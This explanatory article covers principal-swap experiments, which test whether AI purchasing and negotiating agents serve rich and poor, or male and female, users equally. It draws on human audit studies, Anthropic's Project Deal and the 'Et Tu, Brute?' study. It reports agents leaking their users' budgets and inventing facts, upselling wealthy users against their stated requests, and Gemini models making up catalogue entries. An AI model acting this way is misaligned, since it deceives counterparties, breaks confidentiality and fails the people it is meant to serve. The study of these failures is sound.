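# Principal-Swap Experiments: Testing Whether an AI Agent Serves Different People Equally Well

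## What is a principal-swap experiment, and what does it take from correspondence studies?

A principal-swap experiment tests whether an AI agent serves different people equally well. The experimenter gives identical copies of one language model the same task on behalf of people who differ in a single trait, such as wealth, gender or nationality, and compares what each person gets. The method adapts the correspondence study from economics, in which researchers answer job advertisements with matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

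In a hypothetical experiment, two copies of a model are told to buy the same used hatchback, listed at $15,000, for as little as possible. Both deal with the same seller, who follows a fixed script. Their prompts are identical except for the user's income, which is $400,000 a year in one and $28,000 in the other. Over several hundred purchases each, the rich user's copy pays $14,300 on average and the poor user's copy pays $13,900. The rich user therefore pays an average of $400 more for the same car, and only the stated income can have caused the difference.

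People already hand such purchases to software. Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down*, describes CarEdge, an American company that charges car buyers $40 for a month's use of an AI negotiator. The company creates a separate agent for each customer, and the agent contacts dealers from its own email address and phone number. By September 2026, CarEdge was reporting more than 137,000 negotiation sessions, though Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) warns that nobody has audited that figure. Some sellers have agents too. DealershipGuy's *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026) covers a sale with AI on both sides.

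A customer of such a service sees only their own deal and cannot know what the same agent would have obtained for somebody else. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people are poor at sensing the difference. Anthropic had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, a coin flip decided whether each person got the company's strongest model at the time or its smallest. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model handled the sale and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Project Deal changed the model and kept the people, whereas a principal swap changes the person and keeps the model. But if people miss a disadvantage of that size, user complaints will not reveal unequal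 service, and someone has to test for it deliberately.

### The terms and the gap

Most of the vocabulary comes from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The *principal* is the person for whom an AI agent shops, negotiates or gives advice, and the *agent* is the language model that does so. The *counterparty* is the person or AI on the other side of the deal, such as the seller of the hatchback in the example. A *cue* is the text that indicates the trait to the model. Cues can be direct, such as a stated income, or less direct, such as a first name, a pronoun or a bank's email in the user's inbox.

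What the experiment measures is the *gap*, the average outcome for one kind of principal minus the average for the other. Write *Y* for the outcome (here the price paid), *c* for the cue, and *x* for everything else that goes into a run: the model, its settings, the task, the instructions and the seller's script. Then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid c = \text{rich},\, x] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid c = \text{poor},\, x]$$

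The 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average over endlessly many runs. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can end in a different price each time, and the experimenter would learn very little from a single pair of purchases. In practice, the experimenter runs each version many times and subtracts one average from the other, which in the example gives 14,300 − 13,900 = 400. The *x* must be the same in both versions. If the rich user's prompt also asked for "something nice", Δ would mix the effects of the income and the request, and the experimenter couldn't separate them afterwards.

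Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, apply the same formula to agents that recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. Their outcome is the mean price of the agent's five recommendations, and their gap is that mean for high-wealth users minus the mean for low-wealth users. They invented 32 users, one for every combination of five two-valued attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. High-wealth and low-wealth users therefore have the same mix of the other four attributes. All 32 users are named Alex, and their requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", reveal nothing about money. The catalogue of 200 options and their prices is also fixed, so a gap can arise only from which options the agent recommends.

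Bargaining calls for two more terms. A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept before walking away, and its *surplus* is what it gains from a deal compared with that price. A buyer who would go up to $14,500 and pays $13,900 has a surplus of $600. When both principals have the same reservation price, a $400 gap in price is also a $400 gap in surplus, with the sign reversed. When the reservation price changes along with the cue, the comparison breaks down, because an agent that pays more for the user with the higher limit may simply be using the room it has. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, a benchmark for negotiating agents, puts surplus on a common scale:

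$$\text{normalised surplus} = \frac{v - r}{v^{*} - r}$$

Here *v* is the value of the deal to the principal, *r* is the value at the reservation price, and *v\** is the best value an agent could reach while staying loyal to its principal. A deal at the reservation price scores 0 and the best attainable deal scores 1, so results from a bicycle sale and a disputed hospital bill can go into the same average.

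### Matched applications

The model for this design is the *correspondence study*, a field experiment that sends matched written applications differing only in a cue to group membership. British researchers began using it to study minority job seekers in about 1970. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

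The researchers began with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and moved each career to the other city by replacing its schools and employers. They then sorted the résumés into a better and a worse pool. To choose first names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s for ones far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not perceive them as African-American, even though they were distinctively so in the birth records. Most advertisements got four résumés, two from each pool. Within each pool, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Employers who wanted an interview left a message on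 a voicemail line that the researchers had set up.

Résumés with White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 percent. In the formula, *Y* is 1 for a callback and 0 for no callback, so the gap is 3.20 percentage points. Applicants with White-sounding names could expect about one callback for every 10 applications, and applicants with African-American-sounding names about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in skill or experience could not explain the result. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for African-American-sounding ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

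Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. A callback is a crude outcome, and they could not convert the gap into lost jobs or wages. For 83 percent of the advertisements, none of the study's applicants got a callback, so the results don't show how those employers would have chosen between them. Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Some employers may overlook the signal, and others may infer more than race from a name, or assume that qualities not listed on the résumé vary more in one group than in the other, a difficulty that carries over to language models.

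### Bargaining face to face

The closest human precedent for principal swaps is a study of car dealers, because it measured prices, which carry more information than callbacks. The study was an *in-person audit*, a field experiment in which matched human testers from different groups apply or bargain face to face. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to 153 Chicago-area dealerships, where they bargained over 306 new cars. Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and negotiated for the same model. One was always a white man.

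Ayres and Siegelman made their testers as similar as they could. All were aged 28 to 32, had three or four years of education after high school and, in the researchers' judgement, had average looks. They wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and gave the same answers about their jobs and addresses. They memorised a script over two days of training. Each tester chose a car, told the dealer they needed no loan, and waited for an offer. Their first counteroffer was the researchers' estimate of what the dealer had paid for the car. After that, testers at some dealerships split the difference with the dealer each time, while at others they raised their bid by a fifth of the gap between it and the sticker price. The session ended without a purchase when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to keep bargaining.

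The outcome was the dealer's profit on each offer, meaning the price minus the estimated cost.

| Tester type | Number of testers | Number of tests | Average profit on first offer | Average profit on final offer | Gap in final offers, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 18 | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | – |
| White women | 7 | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | +$92 |
| Black women | 8 | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | +$411 |
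| Black men | 5 | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | +$1,101 |

The gaps for black men and black women are statistically significant, but the $92 gap for white women is not. Haggling did not narrow the gaps for black testers. In 43.5 percent of the pairs, the dealer's opening offer to the white man was lower than the final offer the other tester negotiated. Ayres and Siegelman could not determine what caused the gaps. They leaned towards the view that dealers used race and gender to guess the most a customer would pay. They found less support for hostility as the cause, though testers did report some racist and sexist remarks.

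### What identical copies improve

Matching people is hard, and Ayres and Siegelman conceded that some differences between their testers "undoubtedly remained". The largest number in the table, $1,101, comes from only five men. If they bargained a little less convincingly than the eighteen white men did, part of that figure reflects their bargaining rather than how the dealers treated them. The researchers looked for differences between individual testers and found few, but they acknowledged that they could not test for differences that go along with race or gender. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) cites their study for this problem, because live testers' behaviour or demeanour might vary with race and be the real cause of the unequal treatment.

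The ranking of the groups also changed between studies. In an earlier test of Chicago dealerships, published in 1991 and described in *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995), black women fared worst, with dealers asking them for more than three times the markup they asked of white men. In the larger study, black men fared worst. Dealers may have changed between the two studies, but each group had so few testers that the difference may also have come from the individual testers.

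Testers who know what a study is looking for can also bias its results. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that training for an earlier hiring audit began with an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects a cold reception may unintentionally provoke one. Ayres and Siegelman avoided this problem by telling their testers only that the study concerned how sellers negotiate. The testers did not know that a second person would visit the same dealership.

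Two copies of a language model share every weight, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to text, so they don't differ in demeanor or appearance as two people would. The experimenter can also prove that the two copies' instructions match. Liu's benchmark, for example, includes an automatic test that the agent's starting prompt is byte-for-byte identical in all seven versions of a situation, which differ only in the counterparty's tactics. In a principal swap, the equivalent test would allow only the cue to differ.

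Running many copies of an agent is also quicker and easier than sending testers to car dealerships. The car study took 42 months, and scheduling trouble and discarded tests reduced its 404 visits to the 306 in the main analysis. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, combined 40 names with 42 prompts and repeated each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Priyanshu and colleagues made about 325,000 runs on 13 models. With this many runs, an experimenter can detect a gap far smaller than $1,101 and check whether it persists when the task is worded differently.

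A fresh copy of a model also keeps no record of earlier runs, so the experimenter can give the same decision-maker the rich and the poor version of a task a thousand times without one run affecting the next. Human employers remember earlier applications, and those who recognize a test tend to discriminate less while it lasts. For that reason *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a recent résumé audit that sent four applications to each job opening, spaced them out so that no employer got more than one a day.

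Experiments on language models can also include a control in which the agent has no information about its principal. No in-person audit can do this, because a dealer always sees the tester's race and gender. Priyanshu and colleagues include such a control. With it as a baseline, an experimenter can divide a $400 gap between a rich and a poor user into how much more the rich user pays than the baseline and how much less the poor user pays.

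All of this makes the comparison cleaner but not broader. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the employers behind more than a thousand advertisements, while a hundred thousand runs of one model still test only one decision-maker.

### Judging a person and representing one

Much of the work that adapted the correspondence study to language models put the model in the employer's place. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had models assess applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, varied the cues to race and gender, and found moderate disparities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) scaled the design up to 24,024 pairs of profiles, each pair identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. The findings of such audits differ even in direction. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) lists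 some that found favouritism towards women and minorities and others that found penalties against minority applicants. Even if the results agreed, they would be an unreliable guide to personal agents, because the model in these audits has a different job, which is to judge the person whose trait varies.

Salinas and colleagues come a step closer because their models advise a user, but the name they vary belongs to somebody else. In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Nyarko says that when a user asked how much to offer for a used bicycle, the model suggested about $150 if the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 if the seller had a black-sounding one. For cars, the figures were $18,000 and $16,000. The bias hurts the black seller but may save the user money, so the biased answer could even serve the principal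 better.

The same kind of difference means something else when the name belongs to the user, because the AI is then supposed to be working for the person it treats differently, not judging them as an applicant. Nyarko gives the example of a financial-advice chatbot that has access to its users' names and recommends more cautious investments to those whose names sound black.

Human agents in that position owe their principals duties that employers do not owe applicants. Liu takes five of them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law: loyalty to the principal, staying within the authority the principal has granted, confidentiality, candour and diligence. An employer may reject a good applicant for any lawful reason and has no duty to work on that applicant's behalf. A negotiator who presses hard for one client and gives up early for the next has failed the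 second client, even if both get a deal. Liu's benchmark checks such duties one principal at a time. A principal swap also compares results across principals, so it can reveal an agent that keeps every deal within its principal's limit but gets more for some principals than for others.

The comparison is also more informative than it is in hiring, where applicants compete for one job. Each copy of the agent buys a car in a separate run, so a good price for one user doesn't stop the other from getting the same price. If the agent gets the hatchback for $13,900 on behalf of the poor user, it could have gotten that price for the rich user too.

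Researchers have found the same kind of inequality among human advisers and representatives. For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024) sent trained men and women posing as potential clients to all 65 local financial advisory firms in Hong Kong. Advisers at the financial planning firms were more likely to tell women than men to buy only individual securities or only local ones, which is poor advice because it leaves a client badly diversified. For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) emailed American state legislators asking for help registering to vote, and the legislators were less likely to reply when the sender appeared to be black. These two studies resemble a principal swap more closely than any hiring audit does, although their outcomes are harder to measure in dollars.

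A gap alone doesn't prove harm. Priyanshu and colleagues note that on their own measure, a wealthy traveller may be happy with a more expensive seat, and the harm is clear only when the user has asked for the cheapest option and the agent recommends something else. The hatchback buyers asked for the lowest price, so a higher average price means they got worse service.

The change of role also shifts where unequal treatment can begin. Ayres and Siegelman's dealers could see their customers. A dealer who negotiates with a CarEdge agent sees an alias, and so cannot charge a customer more for an undisclosed race, gender or income. The buyer's own agent may have that information. If two such buyers still pay different prices, the difference has to come from what their agents ask for, give away or accept.

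## Whose behaviour produces the difference: the agent's, the other side's or the user's?

In the hatchback example, the rich user's agent paid $400 more. Only the agent's own bargaining could explain this, because the seller followed a script and both users gave the same instructions. Real sellers don't follow scripts, and real users don't give identical instructions. Outside the experiment, a buyer's wealth can affect the price by three routes:

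- The agent bargains differently. It knows that its user is rich, so it opens with a higher bid or stops haggling sooner.
- The counterparty learns the trait and responds. A seller who discovers that the buyer earns $400,000 a year may hold out for more, even if the agent bargains as it would for anyone.
- Users write different instructions. One buyer types "get me this car by Friday", while another sets out an opening bid, a list of the car's faults and a point at which to walk away.

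The remedy depends on whose behaviour produces the difference. Retraining the agent won't stop a seller from charging rich people more. An alias like the ones CarEdge uses can keep the seller from finding out that a customer is rich, but it doesn't help a customer who gives the agent poor instructions.

Some experiments are designed to isolate the effect of one party's behaviour. Ayres and Siegelman's testers all used the same script, so the gaps in their prices should have come from the dealers. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, a fixed catalogue replaced the seller, so only the agent could react to the user's wealth. When both sides bargain freely, the experimenter has to take extra steps to separate the parties' effects.

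### Telling one side at a time

A *two-by-two design* separates the first two routes. Suppose the hatchback's seller is now a second language model, free to bargain as it likes. The experimenter can state the user's income in the agent's prompt, in the seller's prompt, in both or in neither. Under each of these four conditions, the experimenter runs the purchase many times for the rich user and many times for the poor one, then calculates the gap. These invented figures show how much more the rich user pays:

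| | Seller doesn't know the income | Seller knows the income |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent doesn't know the income** | $0 | $500 |
| **Agent knows the income** | $300 | $950 |

When neither side knows the income, the rich user's runs and the poor user's runs are set up identically. The gap should then be zero apart from chance, and a larger one would point to a mistake, such as a bank statement left in a folder the agent can read. The gap is $300 when only the agent knows (the agent effect) and $500 when only the seller knows (the counterparty effect). When both know, the rich user pays $950 more. That is $150 above the $800 sum of the two effects, and this extra amount is the *interaction*.

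In symbols, Δ takes a first subscript of 1 if the agent knows the income and a second subscript of 1 if the counterparty does:

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta_{11} - \Delta_{10} - \Delta_{01} + \Delta_{00} = 950 - 300 - 500 + 0 = 150$$

An interaction like this could arise if a seller who knows that the buyer is rich refuses to go below $14,500, and an agent that also knows this accepts the refusal instead of continuing to negotiate. The seller's refusal and the agent's acceptance each cost the user more when the other is present.

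Because of the interaction, the agent's share of the gap depends on whether sellers can see the user's income. If the developer makes the agent ignore income, the gap falls by $300 (from $300 to $0) where sellers cannot see it, and by $450 (from $950 to $500) where they can. An experimenter could average the two reductions and attribute $375 of the $950 gap to the agent and the other $575 to the counterparty, but these figures would not be accurate for either kind of market. It is more useful to report all four gaps and say which condition is closest to the service under test. For an agent that buys under an alias, that would be the condition in which only the agent knows the income.

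The interaction is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. A single gap compares two averages, while the interaction combines eight. If every version has the same number of runs and equally variable prices, the interaction's standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is twice as large, so measuring it as precisely as a single gap takes four times as many runs per version.

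*The Automated but Risky Game*, a study in which language models haggle over real consumer products, has an information set-up like that of the bottom-left cell. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal?* explains that only the buyer's agent knows the user's budget and only the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost. But a budget would be a poor cue for a principal swap, because changing it would also change the reservation price.

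The counterparty may also be a person, and people react to a gender label on software. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi et al. (2025) had more than 400 participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. According to LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, participants exploited AI partners labelled female and distrusted AI partners labelled male about as much as they did human partners with the same labels. They exploited "female" AI even more often than they exploited women. The label described the AI and not a client, so the result doesn't show how a human seller would treat an agent working for a woman, but it makes the counterparty effect plausible even when the two principals never meet.

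### When the agent gives the trait away

The $300 estimate of the agent's effect is correct only if the seller doesn't know the client's income. An agent that bargains in ordinary language can easily reveal it, for instance by writing "my client is a surgeon and would like this settled today".

In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude models traded employees' belongings, and they sometimes gave away information or made it up. One agent looking for a bicycle said in its first post that it could spend up to $100, the entire budget each participant had received. It then told the seller it was short of money, because its user had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. Another agent, while arranging a day out with somebody's dog, falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. A counterparty can respond to invented details like these as readily as to real ones.

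Even occasional leaks can distort the results badly. Suppose that the hatchback agent reveals the income in 40 percent of the runs in which only the agent should know it, and that the seller then bargains as if it had known from the start. The measured gap becomes

$$0.6 \times 300 + 0.4 \times 950 = 560$$

The experimenter would report an agent effect of $560 instead of $300. The interaction would be 950 − 560 − 500 = −$110, so the two reactions would seem to offset each other when they actually reinforce each other. Information can also leak from the seller to the agent. A seller who writes "on your salary you won't miss another $500" tells the agent something it was not supposed to know.

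The simplest check is to search the transcripts for the user's income, job and employer, and for words such as "budget" or "afford". This search misses clues in the style of writing. PsyPost's *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* describes experiments in which people read negotiation transcripts and rated the negotiators. They rated the women as warmer and more competent, whatever gender label the researchers had attached. Wording can evidently convey something associated with gender even when the label is wrong.

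To catch subtler clues, the experimenter can give the agent's messages to a fresh copy of the model that plays the seller and ask it to guess whether the user is rich or poor. With 400 transcripts, half from each kind of user, random guessing would get about 200 right. A score of 208 would be unremarkable, but 290 would mean that the messages reveal the user's income. The experimenter should hide the prices first, because an agent that offers more on behalf of rich users reveals their wealth through its offers, and the agent effect is already meant to measure that behaviour.

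It is safer to block leaks in every run than to delete the transcripts that contain them. An agent might mention its user's wealth mainly when the talks are going badly, in which case deleting those transcripts would leave an unrepresentative set of easy deals. To block leaks, a separate model could rewrite each message in neutral language, or the two sides could exchange only numbers. A scripted seller that responds only to the size of an offer cannot react to leaks at all, but using one reveals nothing about how real sellers pick up hints. *Used Car Salesbots?* studies such hints directly, examining how readily bargaining agents disclose, withhold or misrepresent private information, and how readily they trust what the other side tells them.

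Whether a leak counts against the agent depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The $300 measures how hard the agent bargains. But a customer who pays more because the agent mentioned their salary is still badly served, and the agent has breached confidentiality, one of the duties in Liu's benchmark. The $560 is a better measure of what the agent costs that customer.

### When users write the instructions

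A principal swap rules out the user's behaviour as a cause of the difference by giving every user the same instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra instead let people write their own instructions and gave the agents no information about who wrote them.

The agents bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Every participant wrote one strategy for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could test their own in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus was the average surplus of their two agents divided by 1,000, so a participant whose agents gained $2,500 as buyer and $1,500 as seller would earn $2. A failed negotiation earned nothing. Everyone had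 the same goal and information, so differences in taste or budget should not have affected the results.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* puts the number of participants at 299, with another 304 in a comparison experiment where people bargained for themselves. The researchers inserted each strategy into a standard template, ran every agent on the same model and paired buyers with sellers in a round robin, with up to 12 rounds of bargaining. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers built from written personas, so it has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter, but its main percentages agree with the ones Imas has presented.

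Knowing who wrote the instructions helps a great deal to explain the variation in prices, so the model's randomness did not cause all of it. In *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of Imas's seminar of the same title, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that the writer's identity accounted for 73 percent of the variation. The text of the instructions, which the researchers converted into numerical summaries called embeddings, explained 63 percent. The writers' measured characteristics, including demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained 16.9 percent. These shares overlap, since a person's character may influence what they write, and what they write determines how the agent bargains.

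The 73 percent is weaker evidence about people than it looks. Each author submitted only one strategy per role, so the effect of the author can't be separated from the effect of that particular text. The same person might write something quite different a week later. The 16.9 percent is better evidence that outcomes follow lasting differences between people, but having only 299 authors limits how precisely those differences can be measured, even with tens of thousands of pairings.

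Gender was one of the characteristics that predicted outcomes, and *Agentic Interactions* (2026) notes that some patterns were the reverse of those in human bargaining. According to eLLMo, women who sold the car themselves did worse than men, but selling agents did better with instructions written by women than with instructions written by men. Gender alone explains at most the 16.9 percent that all the measured characteristics explain together, and possibly far less.

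The reversal also doesn't prove that gender caused the difference. The researchers could not assign gender at random, and the women in the sample may have differed from the men in other ways, such as how often they used chatbots. The model may also have picked up hints of gender from the writing, which would make the first route a possible explanation again. An experimenter could test this by having a separate model rewrite all the instructions in one style without altering the strategy. If the gender difference disappeared, the style must have caused it.

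In the podcast interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas argues that wording irrelevant to the task can change the persona a model adopts, and with it how the model bargains. He also says that the agents did not follow human norms such as splitting the difference unless instructed to. eLLMo reports that about 35 percent of the human deals divided the surplus equally, compared with about 14 percent of the agents' deals. The variance of the agents' outcomes was 16.5 percent higher than that of the humans' outcomes, a modest increase of about 8 percent in standard deviation. Many people had expected agents that share a model to produce more uniform prices.

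Andrey Fradkin, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that the pattern would persist in real markets. He expects personal assistants to hand negotiations to specialist bargaining agents, which would depend less on the user's exact words. Imas agreed that designers could avoid the effect this way and described his result as an existence proof.

The experiment shows that women and men can end up with different prices even when the agent does not know their gender. It cannot show whether an agent that knows its user's gender would treat women and men differently when they give it the same instructions, which only a principal swap can test.

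### The same people with a different model

Project Deal varied the model instead of the person and based each agent's instructions on an interview. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a prompt for that person's agent. In two of the four markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, a coin flip decided whether each person had Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the market whose deals the participants carried out, the agents agreed 186 sales worth a little over $4,000.

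For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. The $27 difference on the folding bicycle was far from typical. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The coin flips determined who got which model but not which sales took place, and Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, the Opus seller's advantage was $3.64.

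The participants rated the deals for fairness and also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Twenty-eight people had been represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to rank their Opus results higher for the result to stand out from chance. The experiment therefore suggests that many users would not notice the difference, but it cannot rule out that users notice it a little.

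Project Deal does not show whether either model treats rich and poor users differently, because it did not vary users' traits. But it does reveal a gap that a principal swap would miss. If wealthier users pay for stronger models, they will get better prices even when every model treats all its users alike.

The two experiments also differ on what matters most. Imas and his co-authors found that the instructions mattered greatly and that better models made little difference. In Project Deal, the model mattered, and telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic acknowledges this finding is "somewhat in tension" with the other study.

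Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that AI agents differ greatly in negotiating skill. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), based on a competition between agents with human-written prompts, found that warm agents got better results than cold ones, so an agent's manner can affect the outcome even if aggression doesn't help.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the instructions were produced. The Camry experiment used complete written bargaining strategies. In Project Deal, people told an interviewer what they wanted, and the resulting prompts may have differed much less in quality. The test of aggression was also crude, since Claude read the interviews and sorted participants only by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining. Participants also chose their own style, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways.

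If interviews do even out the quality of instructions, they could also reduce inequality from the third route. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning people either to write their own strategy or to answer an interviewer's questions, then comparing the gender gap in the two groups. The experimenter could also add a randomly chosen gender to each agent's prompt, regardless of who wrote the instructions, to measure how much of the gap comes from the instructions and how much from what the agent is told about its principal.

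## Do purchasing agents pick dearer options for wealthier users?

Most models tested recommend more expensive options to wealthier users, at least when the request leaves the price open. In the largest test, *Et Tu, Brute?* by Priyanshu and colleagues, 13 models chose from fixed catalogues for invented users. The flights that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was about $20 for Opus and GPT-5 but $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

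### What the agents could find out

The flight catalogue lists 200 tickets from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883. The 200 insurance plans cover a single person in one Colorado zip code and cost between $85 and $1,350 a month. The 200 computer science PhD programmes range from a net cost of $61,000 a year to a net gain of $20,000, since some pay their students more than they charge. The agent searches a catalogue ten results at a time, then recommends five options.

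What it can learn about its user depends on which of 14 access conditions the run belongs to:

- In the control condition, the agent gets no information about the user.
- In one condition, the researchers paste the user's whole profile into the prompt.
- In six conditions, the agent can look up the profile with a tool, one attribute at a time. The tool reveals all five attributes in one of these conditions and withholds a different attribute in each of the other five.
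- In the remaining six, the agent sees an inbox of ten emails instead of a profile. It may open none, two, four, six, eight or all of them.

The agent does not have to look at personal data, but most models did so almost every time. When the tool revealed everything, six of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in every run. Only Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, did so in fewer than half of its runs.

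Each user sends 20 prompts, which pair each of four requests with each of five neutral remarks, such as "I need to make a decision soon". Thirteen models, three catalogues, 32 users, 20 prompts and 13 conditions (all except the control) make 324,480 runs, almost the whole experiment, so each combination ran only once. A gap is reliable here because it averages over many users and wordings.

### The gaps, model by model

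These are the gaps when the agent could look up the full profile, averaged over all four requests. A positive number means the agent recommended more expensive options to wealthy users.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
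| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Twelve of the 13 models have a positive gap in every cell shown. Priyanshu and colleagues report that only eight systematically favour more expensive options for wealthy users, but don't name them. They presumably counted only models with a statistically significant gap in every catalogue with usable data.

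When the agent may not open any emails, it sees only subject lines, which are identical for rich and poor users. The gaps in this condition therefore give a rough idea of how large a gap chance can produce. For flights, the 13 gaps run from −$11 to +$6. By this standard, the flight gaps of GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-2B are barely distinguishable from noise, while the other eleven, all $74 or more, are far too large to be chance.

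The dashes mark cells in which fewer than half of a model's completed runs passed a check that the recommended options existed and had plausible prices. Gemini models sometimes made up catalogue entries, and the runs that passed may be unrepresentative. The paper's appendix still reports gaps for these cells, including $11,081 a year for Gemini 3 Flash on PhD programmes, but they are weak evidence. The same table shows a gap of $23,867 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the condition with no opened emails, even though the model had no way of knowing which users were rich.

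More capable models were not reliably more even-handed. Within the GPT-5 generation, the flight gap grew with model size, from $13 to $74 to $107, though the later GPT-5.5 had a slightly smaller gap of $92. Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the test, also had the largest effect relative to the ordinary spread of prices. GPT-5-nano was not reliably even-handed either. It looked up the user's finances in 87 percent of runs and hardly acted on them when choosing flights, but when the researchers pasted the profile into its prompt, its gap rose to $64 on flights and $128 on insurance.

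Wealthy users did get better flights and insurance for the extra money. Their flights were more often direct, with premium airlines and in better cabins, and their insurance plans had lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). In the PhD catalogue, agents steered wealthy users towards higher-ranked programmes and poor users towards fully funded ones. This may put poor users at a disadvantage, because a student who would have won a scholarship to a better university may never hear of it. *Where Should I Study?* (2025), a test of university recommendations, found that the reputation score of the universities suggested by a Mistral model fell by 41 percent for lower-class profiles.

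### Compared with an anonymous user

When agents had information about the user, they recommended flights that cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users than in the control condition. For insurance, they recommended plans that cost $172 a month more for wealthy users but only $14 less for poor users, so anonymous users got plans that cost nearly the same as those for poor users. Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this as upselling, with agents mostly steering wealthy users toward more expensive options rather than adjusting equally in both directions.

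A few very expensive options could have exaggerated the upward movement, so the researchers replaced each price with its percentile rank in the catalogue. The wealthy users' share of the total movement then rose from 62 to 70 percent on flights and from 93 to 96 percent on insurance. On PhD programmes, by contrast, both groups moved slightly down the price ranking, and poor users moved further.

The control condition is the weakest part of the data because it has only about 15 runs per model and catalogue (182 to 214 per catalogue across all models), compared with 640 in every other condition. The $14 reduction for poor insurance buyers is indistinguishable from zero. If an agent recommends cheap options to anyone it knows nothing about, it has little room to go lower for a poor user and plenty of room to go higher for a rich one. That could explain why, when users simply asked for an option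 without stating a preference, recommendations moved up 35.9 percentile points for wealthy users and down only 2.4 for poor users.

### "Find the cheapest"

The four requests in the flight task are "Find me a flight", "Find the cheapest", "Most comfortable" and "Under $200". The first and third let the agent decide how much to spend, and a wealthy user may want a more expensive flight.

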